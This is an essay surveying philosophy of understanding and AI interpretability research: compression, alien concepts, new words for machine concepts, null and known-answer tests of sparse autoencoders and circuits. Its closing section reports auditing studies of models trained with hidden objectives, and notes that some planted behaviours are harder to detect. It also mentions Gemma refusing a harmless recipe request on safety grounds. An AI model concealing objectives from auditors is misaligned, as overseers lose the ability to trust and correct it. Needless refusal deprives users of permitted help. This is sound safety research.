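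The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that understanding was a subjective by-product of science and of no philosophical interest. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks disagreed, and in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003) they proposed a general criterion for understanding. In the version given in *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026), a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can foresee its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, anyone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see why a sealed can may burst in a fire. The heat makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon when their explanation of it rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself.

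A theory that passes this test is intelligible, but one that fails could still be intelligible in some other way. Whether a theory passes also depends on people's skills. Some astrophysicists grasp a simulation by picturing how the system evolves, while others want a mathematical derivation. Merely running the simulation isn't enough for either group, because a complicated simulation can match an observed signal without its makers knowing which of their assumptions produced the match. The owners of a superhuman model have much the same problem.

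A reviewer of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that just-so stories seem able to meet these conditions. The objection matters for interpretability because a chess commentator's story about an engine can be easy to reason with, be consistent, and fit the games that inspired it, yet still be wrong about the next game.

Another account, from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, ties understanding to compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise it, people understand a set of observations when they have an explanation that condenses the data and lets them reproduce it or predict more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that not every compression provides understanding, since a zip file doesn't obviously help anyone understand more than the original file does.

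A pendulum shows why. Suppose a camera records its angle ten times a second for an hour. Each swing there and back takes exactly two seconds, and friction is negligible, so the 36,000 readings are the same 20 numbers repeated 1,800 times. A zip program stores roughly those 20 numbers and instructions to keep copying them. For small swings, a physicist would write

$$\theta(t)=\theta_0\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{T}\right),\qquad T=2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}},$$

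where $\theta_0$ is the starting angle, $L$ the length of the string and $g$ the strength of gravity. Both descriptions are tiny, and both give back the whole recording. But someone with the formula also knows what would happen if the string were four times as long. Since $\sqrt{4}=2$, each swing would take four seconds. Someone who remembers only that longer pendulums swing more slowly can get the direction right with no arithmetic, which is what de Regt asks for. The zip file contains nothing about length or gravity, so it is no help with any other pendulum.

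*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats the two accounts as complementary, because a compressed description is often easier to reason with. Even the zip file has some value, since somebody who worked out its format would discover that the motion repeats every 20 readings. Interpreting a network is similar. Training compresses a large amount of data into parameters, and the interpreter hopes to find something like the physicist's formula in them, but there may be no such formula, or none that a person could use.

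### Reasons to expect a limit

In a 2009 paper on computer simulation, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. If the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of this, the process is essentially opaque. Scientists then have to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, which Humphreys called the "anthropocentric predicament."

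By this definition large networks are opaque, and probably essentially so, because nobody can follow billions of operations. But a network whose steps nobody can follow may still use concepts that people can understand. Nobody can follow the molecules in a litre of air, yet physicists understand air well in terms of temperature and pressure. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, point out that complicated networks can learn simple representations. They also describe a more worrying case for interpreters, in which people identify the features a model tracks and what each one does, but the features still look arbitrary or "gerrymandered".

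*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues more bluntly that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so no human can fully understand a mind that has vastly more. The argument depends heavily on the word "fully", and in that sense physicists don't fully understand a litre of air either.

The philosopher Colin McGinn made a more careful case for a limit in 1989, though he was writing about consciousness. He called a mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Rats are closed to some ideas that monkeys can form, and monkeys to some that humans can. McGinn thought humans might be closed to whatever connects the brain with consciousness, even if the connection is natural. Applied to machines, his argument implies that a network could rely on a real pattern in chess or chemistry that humans cannot conceive. The argument supports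 only the possibility of such patterns, and it gives no way to tell whether a particular subject is closed to us or just difficult.

Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, gives an example from particle physics. Top quarks are unstable, so physicists identify them by what they decay into. The traditional method looks for signs that theory predicts, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. Neural networks trained on simulated data without such guidance do significantly better. Physicists have tried to explain this by extracting familiar quantities from the network, but according to Schwartz the network always outperforms those quantities. He thinks its power comes from the part they don't capture, and that this part will grow.

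Schwartz suggests that machines may have concepts more powerful than symmetry that humans will never understand. In his view, physicists prize symmetry because it makes laws easier for people to work with, so a machine may have less use for it. Krenn and colleagues had suggested that a machine that really understands something should be able to teach it to a person. Schwartz replies that the person may be unable to learn it, just as a cat can't learn calculus from us.

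The gap in the top-quark case is good evidence that the interpretations are incomplete, but not that the machine has an alien concept. The gap could come from many weak cues, as Sharkey and colleagues allowed in their review, and each cue could be easy to follow. Schwartz's comparison of brain sizes is a weaker argument. He compares the 540 billion parameters of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, with the 100 trillion connections in a human brain and the 10 trillion in a cat's, and predicts that language models will pass humans by the end of the decade. They may well have more parameters than people have synapses by then. But the most obvious obstacle to teaching a cat calculus is that cats lack language, which people have. Schwartz himself calls good notation, such as Feynman's diagrams, invaluable in physics. If a new notation can make hard physics manageable, what people can grasp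 today is a poor guide to what they could grasp with better aids.

Olah's forecast, as Hubinger reports it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, is more mixed. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer again. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer until models reached about human level, and then to stay crisp but become "quite alien".

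Two image networks give weak support for the rising part of this curve and none for the fall at the end. Hubinger suspects that the fall appears only because Olah imagined a human interpreter working unaided, and that a person helped by AI might keep up. This would work if the AI taught the person to understand the model. If the person merely believed the AI's report, they would be relying on a second oracle without understanding the first.

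### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be understood, and he rejects comparisons between people and cats. If a machine's advantage is speed or memory, people can make up for it with computers, notebooks and patience. Deutsch thinks that claiming any other kind of advantage amounts to saying that part of the world is inexplicable, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural. McGinn would reject that step because he holds that closure is relative to a kind of mind. Something closed to humans could still have a good explanation that only other minds can follow.

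Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the disagreement with sets. Let $C_M$ be the concepts a model understands and $C_H$ those its human interpreter understands. For a chess engine, the fork (one piece attacking two others) may well belong to both. The embarrassment of losing to a ten-year-old belongs only to $C_H$. The machine-only concepts are those in $C_M\setminus C_H$, and the alien concepts $C_A$ are a subset of them:

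$$C_A\subset C_M\setminus C_H.$$

An alien concept is one that people could not learn even with good explanations and aids. If a machine has many concepts that people lack, that is not in itself a disaster for interpretability, because people might be able to learn all of them.

The Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak principle claims this only for most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining the complexity classes to future work. They offer the principle as a conjecture and say they give no arguments for its truth. They state it because, in their view, interpretability research can't succeed unless some version of it holds, which is a good reason to investigate the principle but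 isn't evidence that it is true.

The successes of interpretability so far give only limited support to the view that humans can grasp a machine's concepts. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, most research concentrates on concepts that humans readily understand, and researchers have done little to find important ones that don't fit human categories. Researchers who look mainly for familiar concepts will mostly find those, even if the model contains others.

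### How far the analogy with computers goes

Deutsch models his idea of universality on a result in computer science, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the same comparison. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that can carry out any computation that any other machine of its type can, given the right program and unlimited memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also follow a program, so in principle a person could carry out every computation that a neural network does.

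PaLM needs roughly one multiplication for each of its 540 billion parameters to produce one word or piece of a word. A person doing one multiplication a second by hand, without sleeping, would take about 17,000 years to finish and would still not know why the model produced that word. Universality guarantees only that people could do the exact calculation, whereas De Regt's criterion requires that they can foresee consequences without it. A mathematician can likewise check every line of a proof without understanding why the theorem is true.

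The analogy does answer the argument from finite states. Turing's universal machine also has finitely many internal states, but it makes up for this by writing on an unlimited tape, and people can use paper in the same way. But paper doesn't increase how much a person can consider at one time. An explanation that requires someone to see at once how fifty quantities affect one another could fail even if every sentence in it is clear.

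Length is a separate problem. Computer scientists measure the complexity of some data $x$ by $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on the machine that runs the program, but only up to a constant. For two universal machines $U$ and $V$,

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c,$$

where $c$ is the length of a program that makes $U$ imitate $V$, and is the same for all data. An optimist might take comfort from this. If a person is like a universal machine, then whatever has a short description for the network has one for the person that is at most $c$ longer. Unfortunately $c$ could be huge, because for a human interpreter it would mean learning the network's whole way of representing its subject. The programs in this formula also only have to print the data, as a zip file does, so even a short one might explain nothing.

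Some data have no short description on any machine. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. Networks that do well on new inputs must have learned regularities, so they are more compressible than random strings. But they can still be very long after compression. At two bytes per parameter, PaLM takes up about a terabyte, and an explanation a hundred times shorter would still fill about 10,000 books of a million characters each.

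Olah thought that a complete translation of a network into readable code might be as long as the kernel of the Linux operating system, and that people could still understand it. Programmers maintain the kernel, although probably none of them knows all of it. Similarly, in much of modern science, a research community understands a subject piece by piece, and no member understands the whole. If that counts as understanding, humanity can understand much more than any one person can.

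### Explanations depend on the interpreter

"The bishops will get stronger once the centre opens" explains a chess move to a club player, but not to someone who has just learned the rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation always depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with and on the explanation's purpose. Even precision can be measured in different ways. One explanation may have a smaller average error and another a smaller worst-case error, and different users will have good reasons to prefer different ones.

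What people find also depends on their tools. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but a magnet shows the difference. Similarly, a concept might look alien only because nobody has yet studied it with the right tool.

Demichelis (2026), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that this kind of dependence can never be fully removed, and that people will only ever have partial interpretations of algorithms. Demichelis relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "rabbit part" or "a moment in the life of a rabbit", and pointing at more rabbits won't settle which.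 Interpreters of networks are better off than Quine's linguist in one respect, since they can alter a network's internals and see what changes. But they still have to describe the result in human words, and several descriptions may fit the same experiments.

If Demichelis is right, the incompleteness also applies to human speech, yet people understand one another's talk about rabbits well enough to hunt them. The incompleteness would therefore not be a defect specific to interpretability, or evidence that machine concepts are alien.

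All this makes "beyond human grasp" harder to define. Calculus was beyond every mathematician in the year 1000, though they had the mental ability to learn it. To call a concept alien is to claim that no training, notation or instrument would ever let anyone understand it.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for concepts that only machines have, since familiar words can mislead. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new name would have reminded people that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out. New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" and "boat" do in "houseboat".

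Hewitt and colleagues concede, despite their paper's title, that a long description in existing words may be possible for any concept. Their case for new words therefore rests mostly on convenience and on avoiding wishful labels. They also accept that people can name something without understanding it. In their view, a useful new word has to refer to something just outside the learner's present understanding, such as the AlphaZero chess concepts that researchers taught four grandmasters. They call those concepts "alien, but learnable", which would be a contradiction in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terminology.

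To test the idea, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model. They trained each word on prompts that contained it, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and adjusted only the numbers that represent the new word. Two of their three words were meant to convey human ideas to the machine. The first made Gemma keep to requested lengths much more often, which it had never done on the test instructions before. The second made its answers more varied. Without the second word, Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so heavily when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 that 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of hitting the target, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. The new word improved Gemma's chances a great deal.

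The third word was meant to teach people one of the machine's concepts. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the difference between the best and the worst. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused on safety grounds. On average, Gemma scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. People can get some idea of what Gemma prefers by reading the answers. But Gemma was the only judge, and the experiment didn't test whether people who had studied the word could predict which new answers Gemma would score highly.

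In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma to explain what such words meant. They checked each explanation by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. For a word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" among the synonyms. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym looks like a mistake. The same request cut the median reply from Gemini, a stronger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such terms "machine-only synonyms".

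Across seven simple concepts, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change in Gemma's behaviour, and longer English explanations produced 83%. This check measures whether a model responds to an explanation, so a person may get nothing from an explanation that scores well. "Lack" scores quite well but tells a human reader almost nothing about brevity. An explanation can also score poorly when the concept is easy to grasp. One word made Gemma use "like" more often, and the longer explanation of it produced only 32% of the change.

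The same researchers also trained a word for answers that Gemini would find more probable than a reference answer, a property that few people could judge by eye. The property appeared in 67% of Gemma's answers when they used the new word, and in 28% when they showed it five examples instead. So one model can learn a concept that is defined by another model and that people can't readily describe. This result could reflect an alien concept, or a blend of ordinary properties, such as brevity and plainness, that nobody has listed yet.

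### How much is enough, and what would reveal a limit

Science has never needed complete understanding. Wetzel and colleagues note that physicists learn a lot from idealised models that are strictly false, and they argue that an account of a network doesn't have to match it perfectly to be useful. Krenn and colleagues describe a computer search that predicted a strange form of ammonia, $\mathrm{NH_3}$, at high pressure, with alternating layers of $\mathrm{NH_2}$ and $\mathrm{NH_4}$. The researchers did not follow each step of the search, but they recognised the result as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry. It has since become a general principle that people can apply without any simulation.

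A similar standard seems reasonable for models. Interpreters understand a model well enough for science if they can predict, without running it, what it will do over a stated range of cases, and know roughly where their predictions stop working. This standard is weaker than the one Schwartz wants, but a good story alone would not meet it.

The word "most" in the weak principle can mislead. Suppose a chess engine plays the move a grandmaster would choose in 90 positions out of 100, and wins because of the other ten. Ordinary chess theory would account for most of the engine's behaviour but none of its advantage over the grandmaster. The weak principle could be true for this engine even if all ten moves depended on alien concepts. Interpreters should therefore report how much of a superhuman model's advantage over humans they can explain, as well as how much of its behaviour.

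If people learn a concept and can then apply it correctly in new cases without the model's help, the concept was only unfamiliar, not alien. Each such success rules out one candidate for an alien concept, but no number of successes would prove the strong principle, especially if researchers chose the concepts because they looked teachable.

Evidence for an alien concept is harder to get, because people may fail to learn a concept only because it was taught badly. No general procedure can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, so failing to find a short explanation usually doesn't show that none exists. A persuasive experiment would start with a concept that the model can be shown to use because removing it makes the model play or predict worse. A second model would then have to learn the concept from a modest set of examples, which would show that the concept is coherent and that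 the examples contain enough information to learn it. Finally, experts would study the same examples for months with every available aid and get no better at applying the concept, while the same teaching method worked for other concepts of similar size. McGinn's supporters could reasonably claim such a result as evidence for his view, though Deutsch could still reply that someone may later invent a notation that makes the concept understandable.

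## Tests of interpretation methods where the right answer is known

No human expert can confirm that an interpretation of superhuman play is right, so trust in it depends largely on whether the method that produced it is reliable. Researchers can run the method where there is nothing to find, such as on an untrained network, to see whether it produces a finding anyway (a null test). They can also run it on a system that people already understand, to see whether it recovers what they know (a known-answer test). Popular interpretability methods have failed both kinds of test, and these failures are the best evidence for calling the field pseudoscience. However, interpretability researchers ran most of the tests themselves, which counts in the field's favour.

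### Finding things that aren't there

In the best-known null test, Bennett and colleagues in 2009 put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which neuroscientists use to measure brain activity. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis then identified parts of the salmon's brain as significant predictors of emotional situations. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains, the analysis tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 false alarms. The result contributed to a wider reexamination of statistical methods in neuroscience, but it was not evidence that fMRI fails on living brains.

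In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. They replaced trained networks' parameters with random ones and found that some of the maps still looked plausible. Those maps must have come largely from the image, since the network no longer contained anything it had learned. Maps from other methods did change, so the test could separate better methods from worse ones.

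In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. Transformers are the type of network behind most current language models. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each, including the model before any training and a copy with all its parameters replaced by noise that had the same average and spread as the trained values. They then trained autoencoders on every version, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder.

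A language model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each feature after seeing text that activated it. The same model then used the description to judge whether the right words were marked in other examples. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent meaning. The scores then fell nearly to chance.

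They suspect that language already has the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders are designed to find, because most words and topics are rare, and that a random network preserves or even amplifies this structure. If so, the structure the autoencoder finds is real, but it comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

The trained models still differed from the random ones in a way that the scores missed. For each feature, Heap and colleagues worked out the share $p_t$ of its activity that fell on each token $t$, and from this the entropy

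$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

A feature active only on the word "Tuesday" has an entropy of zero, while one equally active on eight different words has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features become more abstract. In random models, features stayed tied to one or a few words. The description scores also separated trained from random models better at the smallest model sizes.

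Chess may be an easier case than language. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. A useful chess idea such as the fork isn't necessarily rare, so a random network gets less help from the data. Researchers therefore can't assume that a method that fails a null test on language will also fail it on a chess engine, or the reverse.

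In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. An autoencoder learns when each feature should be active and which direction in the network's activity the feature represents. The researchers fixed one or the other at random and trained the rest on 500 million tokens. In another baseline, the directions started at random and could move only a limited distance. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small version of Google's Gemma. The paper compares the baselines with fully trained autoencoders on four measures, including reconstruction.

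| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the network's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions that predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with very few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of the baseline features even had respectable descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

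These numbers are less damaging to sparse autoencoders than they look, because the close matches on reconstruction and editing come from the less restrictive baseline. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction at that limit can be written as $0.8r+0.6u$, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it that training chooses. Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The 0.6 weight on $u$ is far larger than that, so the baseline still had plenty of room to learn.

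When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to between 0.57 and 0.62. Concept detection barely fell, and at one setting it matched the trained autoencoder's score of 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance. Trained autoencoders seem to learn something, but a good score for concept detection is poor evidence of it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

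### Treating an interpretation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that an interpretation is a statistical estimate, inferred from a limited sample of a network's activity under certain assumptions. Its general remedy is for researchers to report a margin of error with each interpretation, as pollsters do, and to test the interpretation against explicit alternatives.

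To do this they have to decide which questions the explanation should answer, what sorts of explanation they will consider, and how to measure mistakes. A question $q$ might be what the network would output if someone switched off a particular component. If $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's actual answer and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, the explanation's expected error is

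$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),S_e(q))\big],$$

where $\mu$ says how often each question comes up and $D$ measures the disagreement. The best explanation is the one with the lowest expected error. Researchers could still choose questions that flatter their favourite explanation, but readers would be able to see that they had.

One alternative to test against is that a random network would have given the same result. Researchers run the method on $B$ randomised copies and count how many score at least as well as the real network. If $k$ copies do, the p-value is

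$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

The p-value is an estimate of how often a random network would do this well.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher trains a probe on layer 6 of a chess network to detect whether the king is in danger. The probe is right 81% of the time on a balanced set of positions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researcher then makes 39 randomized copies of the network and trains a probe on each. These probes are right 75% of the time on average, because even a random network passes on some information about where the pieces are, and two of them reach 81% or more. Counting the original network, the p-value is 3/40, or 0.075, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

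A probe on layer 10 gets 88%, and none of the 39 random copies does as well, so the p-value is 1/40, or 0.025. The improvement to report is 13 percentage points over the random copies, not 38 over guessing. But if the researcher tried all 12 layers and picked the best, the result is more likely to be luck, as in the salmon study. A simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, giving about 0.0042. To get a p-value that low, the researcher would need at least 239 random copies.

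*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs this test on real probes, with 100 random copies each time. One set of probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activity of BERT, an older Google language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain much grammatical information, since a lot of it is already in the words and remains after they pass through random layers.

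A third experiment was more favorable to interpretability. It used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activity inside Pythia-160m. The numbers that represent each word at the input already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by around 25 standard deviations. The trained model therefore adds some geographic information to what its input contains, though much less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

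Besides using fully random copies for comparison, researchers can scramble a single block of the network, shuffle the labels, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Each comparison tests a different explanation of the result. Several need no retraining, so the compute they require is a weak excuse for skipping them on large models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. That seems right, provided researchers don't present the hypotheses as results.

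### Several explanations of one network

An explanation can beat every random baseline even when other explanations do equally well. Whether that matters depends on what the explanation is supposed to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activity, layer by layer. For example, a multiplication table gives the same answers as a pocket calculator within the table's range, so a description of the table is behaviourally faithful to the calculator within that range. It isn't explanatorily faithful, because the calculator doesn't look the answers up.

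Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation even when a network is small enough to check every candidate. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this with logic gates. For example, a network could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either:

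$$(x\lor y)\land\lnot(x\land y)\quad\text{or}\quad(x\land\lnot y)\lor(\lnot x\land y).$$

Researchers often begin by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task by itself, and then work out what the circuit's components do. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one tiny network that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the network.

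They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each might be running. They checked each place with interventions, a stricter test, and still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network that classified handwritten 0s and 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

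*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example in which two different explanations pass the same kind of test. A network copies its input $X$ to two components, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Someone who deletes $B$ finds that $A$ is enough to produce the right output, and someone who deletes $A$ finds that $B$ is enough. Each has found a circuit that reproduces the network's output perfectly. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are symmetrical and equally simple. But if $X$ is 0 and someone forces $A$ to be 1, the output is 1, whereas anyone who thought only $B$ mattered would have predicted 0. Forcing $B$ to be 1 rules out the explanation with only $A$ in the same way, so a correct explanation has to include both components.

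These results conflict less than they seem to with the view of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that a model has exactly one "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Méloux and colleagues showed that common criteria fail to single out an explanation, but better criteria might still do so. In the example with two components, there is a fact about what the network does, and the extra experiment reveals it.

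However, uniqueness is easy to achieve if an explanation must match everything the network does, because the network's own complete computation always qualifies. McCann's annotated copy of a network's parameters matched everything the network did and explained very little. To produce something a person can follow, researchers have to simplify, for example by deciding which levels of activity count as a 1 and which as a 0. Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of consistent ways to make those assignments for a typical circuit. The network may well have a unique computation but no unique explanation that a person can follow.

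Méloux and colleagues note a similar situation in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different things but make the same predictions. Rival explanations of a network are harmless if they give the same predictions for every experiment anyone cares about, but dangerous if they match on the positions a researcher tested and differ on the next one. With a superhuman model, nobody may notice that one of them is wrong. The sensible policy is to report all the surviving explanations and look for an experiment that separates them. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large language models, but anyone who thinks it disappears at scale would have to show why.

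### Recovering a known answer

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the claim, often made by neuroscientists, that their field mainly lacks data. They applied popular methods of analysing brain data to a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level. They could run any experiment they liked on the chip. The methods found interesting structure but didn't give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

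The study shows that interventions, like correlations, can mislead. If removing one transistor stops a chess program but not a word processor, it would be wrong to conclude that the transistor is specialized for chess. It may just be part of a circuit for adding numbers that the word processor doesn't need.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had more success with small transformers trained on clock arithmetic (modular addition). As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the method they found, the network turns each number into a rotation around a circle and then combines the rotations. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. A network can combine the angles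 using a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

It can then score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer scores 1, but on a 12-hour clock an answer one hour off still scores about 0.87. On a second circle that turns five times as fast, the neighbouring answer is 150 degrees away and scores about −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbour, which makes them easier to tell apart. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the trained networks used between three and eight of these speeds, or frequencies.

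Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the networks' parameters and activity and by removing individual frequencies. They then used it to explain why networks trained on this task first memorise their examples and much later, seemingly suddenly, start getting new sums right. They found that the trigonometric method formed gradually before the jump.

This is one of the best results in the field, but it is only partly a known-answer test, because the researchers knew the correct sums but not how the network computed them. In that respect it resembles the work people would like to do on superhuman models. The result is also narrower than it might have seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites later work showing that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

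Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose features they already knew. For the features, they generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, then added about 20 of them at a time to produce artificial activity. They also gave each autoencoder the right dictionary size and the right number of active features, which no one knows for a real model. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs reconstructed about two-thirds of the variation in the activity but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200), while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

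In practice some features are much more common than others. Korznikov and colleagues therefore ran a second version, in which the most common features were active about once in 16 examples and the rarest about once in 300,000. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and recovery for the other three was between 7% and 9%. They recovered almost only the most common features. If a superhuman engine beats grandmasters partly because of ideas that matter in only one position out of ten thousand, those are the ideas a sparse autoencoder is most likely to miss.

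In some known-answer tests, the answer comes from the network itself, so no one needs to understand the task. McCann tested a popular shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of changing a component without changing it. He compared its estimates with the measured effects in five small networks and found a negative correlation in three. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the correlation was 0.05. A slower method, integrated gradients, reached 0.98 on the same model. Researchers could run this kind of check on a chess engine that no grandmaster understands.

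### Planted secrets

Researchers can also create a known answer by training it into a model. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three found the objective. Sparse autoencoders helped, but experiments on the model's behaviour and searches through its training data did too, so interpretability alone doesn't explain the teams' success. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls such exercises "auditing games" and measures a tool by how much better an investigator does with it than without it.

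Interpretability tools have a mixed record in tests where the right answer is known. *AuditBench* (2026) presents 56 language models built to have hidden behaviours, and an automated investigator to examine them. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent the model questions and analysed its replies. Most papers report how a tool performs in isolation, but some tools that worked well that way failed to improve the investigator's results.

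The way researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) warns that tests on narrowly trained models seem to overstate how well interpretability methods work. It cites work in which these methods did worse when the training data for the planted behaviour also included unrelated material. A behaviour planted in a short burst of training may be easier to detect than one learned slowly over months.

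*Pando* (2026) uses an unrealistic task so that the right answer is known exactly. It trains a language model to make yes-or-no decisions according to a randomly chosen decision tree, and an investigator then has to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. The paper argues that failures are still informative, because a method that can't recover a simple planted rule is unlikely to manage something harder. Successes are weaker evidence, since a method can do well on planted rules and badly on everything else.

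### A recent finding about Claude

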